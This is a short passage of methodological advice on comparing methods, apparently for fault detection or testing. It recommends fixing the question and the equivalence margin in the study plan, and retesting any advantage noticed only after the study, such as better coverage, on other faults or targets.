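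An inventor whose method ties on one of the six questions can usually find another on which it seems to win. Researchers should therefore specify the question in the study plan, along with the equivalence margin. If they notice another advantage only after the study, such as better coverage, they need to test it again on other faults or targets.
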